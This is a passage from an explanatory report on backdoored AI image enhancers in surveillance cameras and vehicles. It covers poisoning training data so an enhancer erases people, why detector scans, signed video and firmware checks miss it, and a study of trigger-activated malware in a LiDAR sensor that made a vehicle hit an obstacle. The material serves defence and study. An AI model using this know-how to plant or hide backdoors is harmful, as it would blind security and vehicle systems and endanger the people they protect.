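This is a good result for a narrow task. The test did not include an attack on two exposures at once or on a different number of exposures, and it did not run inside a commercial camera. Domeke and colleagues acknowledge that a harmless, sudden change in lighting may also make exposures inconsistent. Headlights in a car park could cause this many times a night.

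Rejecting the long exposure also discards most of the detail in the shadows. A frame made from the remaining exposures could have roughly the right overall brightness, but the person in dark clothes could be too noisy to detect. Domeke and colleagues measured brightness but did not run a detector on the repaired frames.

The prototype added about 109 milliseconds to each frame, but a camera recording 25 frames per second has only 40 milliseconds per frame. The prototype was unoptimised, so a version built into the camera could be much faster. Domeke and colleagues also suggest slightly randomising the timing of exposures so that a regularly pulsing lamp cannot keep affecting them in the same way. They did not test this, and it could disrupt systems that rely on steady timing.

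### Looking for traces in the finished picture

An owner who has only the finished pictures can look for signs of editing. Zhu and colleagues tried two existing programs on the output of their compromised enhancers and reported the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a program gives a manipulated example a higher suspicion score than a genuine one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect program scores 1.

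IID-Net, an inpainting detector, had an AUC of 0.5 or less. ManTraNet, a detector for many kinds of forgery, reached 0.88 for U-Net but only 0.7 for Restormer.

IID-Net may have failed because a compromised enhancer produces the whole frame, whereas ordinary inpainting puts new pixels into an otherwise untouched photograph. The false background and the real one have both passed through the same network, so they may have similar fine texture.

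Even with an AUC of 0.88, an alarm can miss most manipulated examples. If the scores for genuine and manipulated examples follow bell curves with the same spread, a program with that AUC catches only about 25% of manipulated examples when its false-alarm rate is 1% of genuine ones. With an AUC of 0.7, it catches about 6%. An attacker could probably lower these detection rates by training the enhancer against ManTraNet as well as the discriminator that already penalises unconvincing fills.

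Zhu and colleagues also suggest looking for physical inconsistencies, such as the shadows and reflections that their enhancers sometimes left behind. Forensic experts already check whether the light in a photograph matches the objects in it. An automatic check would have to match each shadow to an object that could cast it, which is difficult at night when there are several lamps.

A fixed camera allows another check, which Zhu and colleagues did not try. The compromised enhancer has to fill in the background behind the person, but the camera recorded the real background before the person arrived. In the video tests, even the most convincing fills typically differed from the empty scene by about 33 brightness levels, compared with about 5 for ordinary denoising errors. Software that compared each frame with a recent view of the empty car park might therefore detect a person-sized area that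 keeps changing as it moves across the tarmac, even though the detector reports nothing there.

Headlights and swaying branches would cause false alarms in this check too. The check would be less effective against an enhancer that combines several frames, which could copy the real background from an earlier frame. A camera in a moving car has no fixed view for comparison.

### Why checking the detector misses the fault

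Defenders have better tools for finding backdoors in detectors. For example, *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces DistScan, which is designed to inspect a detector without knowing the trigger.

A detector first proposes many overlapping boxes, then removes the duplicates in a step called non-maximum suppression (NMS). DistScan runs the detector on clean pictures and measures each class's share of the proposals before NMS. In an untampered detector, these shares are close to the class shares in the training data. A backdoor tends to shift them, even when no trigger is present.

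DistScan measures the shift with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 if two sets of shares are identical. Suppose the training data contained 50% people, 40% cars and 10% bicycles. A detector whose proposals are 50%, 39% and 11% has a divergence of about 0.00015. A detector whose proposals are 30%, 60% and 10% has a divergence of about 0.023, roughly 150 times as large. If the threshold lay between these two values, DistScan would flag only the second detector.

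Wang and colleagues tested 288 detectors, a quarter of them untampered, for backdoors that affect every object in a scene at once. They classified 96.99% of the detectors correctly on average, but this figure is somewhat optimistic because they chose each threshold to give the best accuracy on the detectors being tested. On 18 further combinations of attacks, detector designs and settings, the average AUC was 0.87.

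None of this would reveal a compromised enhancer. DistScan gives clean pictures to the detector and examines the proposals, so a detector trained on clean data passes no matter which camera the owner connects to it. Sending the test pictures through the compromised enhancer first would not help, because they come out looking normal without the trigger. The scan would correctly find no backdoor in the detector, but the system would still miss the intruder.

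Some defences look for the trigger in each picture. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, replace one region of a picture at a time with invented background and check whether a classifier's answer changes. If it does, they treat the region as a possible trigger and remove it. In their tests on classifiers with backdoors, the defence cut the attack's success rate to as little as 1.16%.

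Once a compromised enhancer has removed the person, the picture no longer contains a trigger for this method to find. A defender could instead apply the method to the camera image before enhancement and check the output of the whole system. This might expose the stop-sign patch, since covering the patch would make the sign reappear, but it would not expose the cloak, because the output would still show an empty car park after the cloak was replaced with background.

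Adversarial training can help only if the object is still in the picture, so it does not address manipulation that removes the object. If a developer trained the detector on pictures of bare tarmac labelled as containing a person, it would learn to report people in empty car parks.

It should help more when an attack leaves part of the evidence, as with the altered pictures of Jiang and colleagues, where it helped to a limited extent. Training on dark, blurred or overexposed frames might similarly help a detector find a person after an attack with light or sound, as long as some outline remains. A developer could also train a separate model to recognise the fills that compromised enhancers produce, but it would need examples from many such enhancers because fills from a new one may look different.

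### What a signed video proves

Some surveillance cameras sign their video so that investigators can check whether anyone has altered it. The *Media Signing Specification* (2026) from ONVIF, an industry group that sets standards for network cameras, describes a common method.

The camera compresses the video and computes a hash of each frame, a short code that changes if anyone alters the frame. It signs the list of hashes for each group of frames with a private key and inserts the signature into the video. A viewer uses the matching public key to check that the list came from the camera, and compares the hashes with the frames. Each list also contains a hash from the previous group, so a viewer can detect a change in the order of the groups.

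Signing the video protects the car park's owner against an intruder who edits the recording or replaces it with old footage of an empty scene. An attacker can remove the signatures, but an owner who expects signed video should treat unsigned video as a warning.

ONVIF defines the guarantee as covering changes to the video "since it was transmitted from the device". An enhancer inside the camera alters the video before then. If it replaces the intruder with tarmac, the camera compresses and signs the altered picture, and the check succeeds. The signature proves that the camera produced the picture, but not that the picture matches the scene. Frames spoiled by pulsed light or sound pass the check for the same reason.

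Manufacturers do not always make this limit clear. *Signed Video*, documentation from the large camera manufacturer Axis, describes the check as proof that nobody has manipulated the video since it left the camera. But in a company article, an Axis product manager says that signing inside the camera removes any question of whether someone edited the video "since capture". That is true only if "capture" includes everything the camera's own software does to the picture.

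Cameras can also check their own software. Axis (2023) describes secure boot and signed firmware, which together allow a camera to run only software the manufacturer has approved. This should stop an outsider from installing a compromised enhancer after delivery. These checks do not help if the manufacturer bought a backdoored model from a dishonest supplier and approved it without finding the backdoor.

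Signing is more useful if the enhancer runs on a recorder or server, because the camera then signs the video before enhancement, while the person is still in it. Enhancement changes the frames, so the signature no longer matches the enhanced copy, but an investigator can verify the original if the owner has kept it.

A camera with a built-in enhancer would need to sign data from before enhancement. ONVIF's signing method does not cover raw video, because the format has no place for a signature, but ONVIF lets manufacturers add their own data to the signed stream. The camera could add a small copy of the unenhanced image, or the detector's results on the unenhanced image. An investigator could then find an intruder in the signed data even if the video shows an empty car park.

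## What surveillance systems and vehicles can fall back on

A disagreement alarm or a signed copy of the unenhanced image works only if someone keeps data from before enhancement. A car park owner may have only the enhanced image. A vehicle usually has other sensors, but they help only if the vehicle acts on their data.

### Learned image processing in cameras on sale

At least three large manufacturers already sell surveillance cameras with AI-driven ISPs. Dahua's *As Bright As Daylight* (2024) announced cameras with an AI-ISP chip for colour pictures at night. In April 2026, Dahua (2026) announced a second version for sites such as factories, homes and parking lots. In the press release, Dahua claims billions of parameters and training datasets in the hundreds of thousands but explains neither figure. Zhu and colleagues' data-only attack began to work well when 5% of the training data was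 poisoned. In a training set of 300,000 image pairs, that would mean altering 15,000 pairs. Altering that many would be hard for an outside contributor but not for someone who runs the training.

*The Role of Artificial Intelligence (AI) To Transform Video Imaging* (Anderson, 2024), a paper written with Hikvision, describes models in the company's version that not only remove noise but also reduce motion blur, merge exposures and sharpen important targets such as vehicles and number plates. Developers keep refining these models with new data and feedback, so an enhancer that was clean at purchase could in principle be compromised by an update. Hikvision put the technology into a series of cameras for small and medium businesses (Hikvision, 2025) and later announced that it was extending it to door intercoms.

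The most detailed account is Hanwha Vision's *AI Image Enhancements of Wisenet 9* (2025). Wisenet 9 is a camera chip with two neural processors. One removes noise and the other detects objects in the denoised image, so the design is D(G(x)) on a single chip. Neither processor slows the other down, but the detector still depends on the denoised image. Six camera models used the chip when Rowe reported on their launch in *AI cameras*.

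Hanwha Vision trains its denoiser on the noise of each sensor model. The denoiser classifies every pixel as clean or noisy and replaces only the noisy ones, using data from neighbouring pixels or earlier frames. The company says this prevents the denoiser from inventing objects. But the safeguard depends on the denoiser's own classification. A compromised denoiser that classified a person's coat as noise could replace it with the real tarmac from earlier frames. Nobody has tested such an attack on Hanwha's chip.

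In some of these cameras, later processing steps affect earlier ones. According to Hanwha Vision's *Powering the Next Generation Wisenet 9*, the camera also uses denoised images to judge the scene's brightness range and control exposure. A false image could therefore affect how the camera takes the next one. Hanwha Vision's *AI based Low-light Image Processing Technology* (2021) describes an older technology that uses object detection to decide how strongly to remove noise, and smooths more when the scene seems empty. If the detector misses a person in the dark, the extra smoothing could make that person even harder to find.

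### Raw data and the off switch

The contents pages of Hikvision's *Network Camera User Manual* (2024) list video recording, still pictures, and storage on memory cards, network drives and cloud services, but no option for saving raw sensor data. Hanwha Vision's paper on Wisenet 9 doesn't describe one either, and it presents smaller video files as one of the main benefits of denoising.

Storage is an obstacle to keeping raw frames. A raw frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels at 12 bits takes about 3.1 MB. At 25 frames per second that comes to 6.7 TB a day, but one frame every 10 seconds would need only 27 GB a day. The person walking through the car park would appear in at least one of those frames if they were in view for 10 seconds.

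Hardware that saves an image both before and after the image signal processor (ISP) is cheap. Kühr and colleagues built a testbed that does this with a Raspberry Pi and a small camera, using about $70 of hardware. Both files come from the same exposure, and a detector can run on either. The "raw" file has already been through any processing on the sensor chip, so it would not reveal a fault there.

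It is less clear whether operators can turn learned enhancement off. Hanwha Vision's 2021 paper shows a menu for selecting noise reduction, and an Axis manual describes a setting that trades noise against motion blur. Neither establishes that an owner can bypass a learned denoiser in a current camera. The Wisenet 9 paper does not describe an off switch. Hikvision advertises that its newer cameras automatically determine when to apply wide dynamic range, its name for merging exposures, without manual adjustment.

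A switch to turn off image enhancement would be of limited use against a backdoor, because the owner would have to use it while the intruder was present and would lose the benefit of enhancement at night. The switch would be more useful in an investigation, because someone could film the suspected trigger with and without enhancement and compare the results.

Owners have more fallback options when the enhancer is a separate product. Neitzel's *See what your cameras capture (infographic)*, an advertising feature for police departments, describes software that restores video from existing cameras before it reaches "an analyst or an algorithm". A department that also records the camera's original video can check what the software changed, and it can disconnect the software without replacing a camera.

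### One picture for the alarm, the guard and the investigator

If the car park's camera has a compromised denoiser and a detector on the same chip, the alarm, the guard's screen and the recording all depend on the same false picture. Cameras like these also extract attributes, such as the colour of a person's clothes, so that investigators can search hours of video quickly. The Wisenet 9 chip extracts them from the denoised image, so a search for people in dark coats would miss the intruder. Hanwha Vision's *Smarter Monitoring Starts with Clarity* presents the use of enhanced video for both analytics and forensic search as an advantage, and it is one as long as nobody has manipulated the enhancement.

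A site that records only after an alarm would have no video of an intruder whom the detector missed. Some sites might be set up this way, since Hikvision's manual lists recording as one of the actions an alarm can trigger. The manual also lists alarms for tampering, loss of focus and a change of scene. These should help if someone covers, blurs or turns the camera, but an ordinary view of an empty car park would probably not set them off.

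It also lists alarm inputs, which let an owner connect other equipment. A motion sensor on the fence, for example, would detect the intruder without using the camera's image. But the guard would probably then check the camera, see nobody, and assume a fox had set off the sensor. The site therefore needs a rule that staff confirm such an alarm without relying on the suspect camera, such as by sending someone to look or checking a camera from another manufacturer.

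### Reaching the processing through firmware

An attacker outside the manufacturer can also run code inside a camera. In July 2025, Dahua published a security advisory on two flaws in some of its cameras, CVE-2025-31700 and CVE-2025-31701. Someone who could reach an affected camera over the network could send it specially made packets that overflowed part of its memory, which might crash the camera or let the attacker run code on it. Dahua released corrected firmware and noted that some devices had a protection that made running code less likely.

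The flaws were in the handling of network requests, not in the image processing. But the enhancer is also software on the camera, so an intruder with enough control could try to replace the model, change its settings or alter the finished video. Secure boot may remove such a change when the camera restarts, if it covers the model file.

Neither the advisory nor Zhu and colleagues' study reports a compromised enhancer in the field. An attacker with this much access could replay old video instead, so replacing the enhancer makes sense only if the attacker wants the camera to keep working normally for everyone else.

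### Two cameras with the same enhancer

The obvious remedy is a second camera. Suppose each camera normally misses a person in 10% of cases, and the two fail independently. The chance that both miss the person is

0.1 · 0.1 = 0.01

or 1%. Suppose also that a compromised enhancer raises a camera's miss rate to 98% when the trigger is in view. The table shows how often the system as a whole misses the person, depending on whether one camera's report is enough to raise an alarm. In the last row, both cameras fail at the same moments.

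| Cameras | One report is enough | Both must report |
|---|---|---|
| Two untampered, independent | 1% | 19% |
| One compromised, one independent | 9.8% | 98.2% |
| Both with the same compromised enhancer | 98% | 98% |

A second camera gives no added protection against this attack if it uses the same enhancer as the first. Ten identical cameras give an owner ten views of a car park, but one flaw in the enhancer can make all of them fail. Cameras sold under different brands may also share a chip or a model, and buyers often cannot find out whether they do.

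The independent camera helps only if its detection alone can trigger a response. If both cameras must detect an object, an attacker can defeat the system by compromising one of them. Many operators would still prefer to require both, because that reduces false alarms. If each camera independently raises a false alarm in 1% of empty frames, requiring both cuts the rate to 0.01%, while accepting either raises it to about 2%.

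Real cameras are never fully independent, since darkness and rain affect both. If the two miss rates stay at 10% but the failures have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both miss the person rises to

0.01 + 0.5 · 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.055

or 5.5%. That is still far below 98%. A camera that works differently, such as a thermal one, would share fewer of these failures.

### Where attacks on vehicle cameras have concentrated

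Vehicles have a similar camera pipeline. Kühr and colleagues divide it into the physical world, the sensor, data preparation (which includes the ISP) and the applications that use the image. The applications also send signals back to adjust the ISP and sensor, for example to change the exposure.

Their survey sorts attacks into eight classes. Attackers can

- project or display changing images
- place fixed prints or objects in the scene
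- aim strong light at the camera or at an object
- disturb the sensor with sound or electromagnetic waves
- exploit the image processing
- exploit the row-by-row readout of the sensor
- alter the digital image
- delay the processing of images

Kühr and colleagues rated each attack with a method based on ISO 21434, a cybersecurity standard for road vehicles. They scored impact (I) and feasibility (F) from 1 to 4 and combined them roughly as

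risk = 5 · I · F / 16

rounded, with a minimum of 1. An attack with a major impact (3) and medium feasibility (3) scores 2.8, which rounds to 3. Scores of 4 and 5 count as high risk.

| Layer | Security papers | Attacks with a high risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| Physical world | 14 | 5 |
| Sensor | 15 | 6 |
| Data preparation | 5 | 0 |
| Application | 8 | 2 |

Only five of the 42 papers concern the layer where an enhancer runs. One presents Zhang, Dong and Heide's raw-data defence, and the other four describe attacks on resizing or on a particular ISP. Kühr and colleagues suggest that this layer may lack high ratings only because researchers have studied few attacks on it.

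This scoring also suits a compromised enhancer badly, because a supplier's model may run in every car of a production series and the formula has no term for the number of vehicles. The feasibility score depends on the attacker's knowledge, equipment, expertise and distance from the vehicle. If the impact were severe (4) but the feasibility very low (1), the risk would be 1, the lowest possible score, however many cars ran the model.

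Kühr and colleagues identify five research gaps. They found no work on defences in the physical world, none on the security of colour filters, and little on the ISP. Attacks designed for one processing step still need countermeasures specific to that step. They also warn that a change meant to improve robustness can create a new weakness.

Their own experiment later illustrated that last gap. They aimed a laser at a camera from just below a stop sign 10 metres away. Without HDR the detector missed the sign, and with HDR it found the sign with a score of 0.99. The detector also labelled a building as a train in both cases. The FLASH study, which Kühr co-authored, then used pulsed light to exploit HDR fusion itself.

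### When radar, lidar or a second camera helps

LiDAR uses laser pulses, and radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed. Neither sensor's data passes through the camera's enhancer. If the enhancer erases a pedestrian from the image, the pedestrian still reflects the laser, so the vehicle can brake for the obstacle without identifying it.

LiDAR is a fallback for only some objects. It may register a flat plate on a pole, but its distance measurements do not show that the plate is a stop sign. A stored map could show that a sign should be there, but it would not include temporary signs. A second camera could read the sign if it used a different enhancer.

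The vehicle also needs a rule for when its sensors disagree, and it faces the same choice as the car park. If the software brakes whenever any sensor reports an obstacle, removing the pedestrian from the camera image achieves little, but an attacker who can insert a false obstacle into one sensor's data can stop the vehicle. If the software waits for another sensor to confirm the obstacle, false obstacles do less harm, but hiding a real one from a single sensor may be enough to prevent braking. With only two sensors, a disagreement does not show which one is wrong.

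### Malware inside a lidar sensor

A LiDAR sensor can itself be compromised. Hallyburton and Pajic (2026), in *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, put dormant malware inside one and activated it with a brief light signal from outside. The malware falsified the measurements before any other software received them, much as a compromised enhancer falsifies images before they reach the detector.

Engineers from the manufacturer, Ouster, helped build the modified firmware in a closed test environment, so the study shows what such malware could do and does not reveal a flaw in Ouster's products. Hallyburton and Pajic argue that an attacker could gain access through a component supplier, an update or a maintenance interface. As with an enhancer, the attacker would need access only once.

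They activated the malware from up to about 90 metres away, and on a sensor moving past at up to about 35 mph. They list some of the conditions in which activation succeeded but give no success rate. Outdoors, ambient light sometimes activated the malware by accident, which would make it less stealthy in practice.

The most important tests used a tactical autonomous vehicle whose unmodified production software combined the LiDAR data with images from untampered cameras. When the malware shut the sensor down, the vehicle made an emergency stop. When it added people who were not there, the vehicle swerved and eventually abandoned its route. When it removed a traffic barrel from the data, the vehicle drove into the barrel.

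The cameras were working and uncompromised during the collision. Hallyburton and Pajic think the software relied mainly on LiDAR for nearby obstacles, but they did not inspect how it combined the sensors. Each outcome comes from a single demonstration on one vehicle, so another vehicle with the same sensors might have stopped. Still, the collision shows that adding a second kind of sensor is not always enough.

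The vehicle handled missing data more safely than false data. Software can detect that a sensor has stopped reporting and stop the vehicle, but believable false data showing an empty road would not trigger a stop. Similarly, software can respond to black frames from a camera, but would not respond to an object that has been convincingly removed from the image.

Hallyburton and Pajic prioritize protecting the sensor over checking consistency between sensors. They recommend secure boot, signed firmware, supplier audits, and attestation, in which a sensor proves to the vehicle that it is running approved code. They acknowledge that a valid signature does not help if someone inserted malware before the firmware was signed. Attestation would not help either if a camera's manufacturer had approved a backdoored enhancer.

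### What the law requires

Three sets of rules are relevant to these products, but none requires a camera to keep raw images or prescribes a test for backdoors in an image enhancer.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers most products with software that connect to a network or another device, including surveillance cameras. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. When the main duties take effect on 11 December 2027, manufacturers will also have to protect programs and data against unauthorised changes, list at least the main software components, and take due care that components from other companies do not compromise the product.

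An enhancement model supplied inside a camera should count as such a component, so the law covers it. The camera manufacturer is responsible even if another company trained the model. It is less clear what due care means for a trained model. A list of components can name the model without showing how it was trained, and the trigger search that Zhu and colleagues tested sometimes failed even with full access to the weights. The main duties mostly do not apply to cameras placed on the market before December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies them.

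Article 15 of the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is more specific about the threat but covers fewer systems, because it applies only to high-risk ones. It requires them to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures against data poisoning, poisoned pretrained components and adversarial inputs. High-risk systems generally include those that identify people by their faces at a distance, but probably not those that only report that someone is in a car park.

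The duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in the National Law Review, the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. It moved the start to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Where Article 15 applies, it covers the whole system, so it should cover an enhancer that the provider builds in. This is less clear if the customer connects the recognition software to a camera bought from someone else.

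Cars mostly fall outside both the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes products covered by the EU's vehicle safety regulation. Article 15 of the AI Act does not apply to these products directly, but the EU has to take its requirements into account in future vehicle rules.

The main cybersecurity rule for vehicles is UN Regulation 155, which the EU has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. A manufacturer must operate a cybersecurity management system, assess the risks to each vehicle type, and manage risks from suppliers. It must also monitor attacks and provide data for investigating them. These duties cover cameras with a supplier's enhancer and LiDAR sensors. But the regulation does not mention trained models, so the manufacturer and the approval authority have to decide whether the risk assessment should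 include a hidden trigger in such a model.
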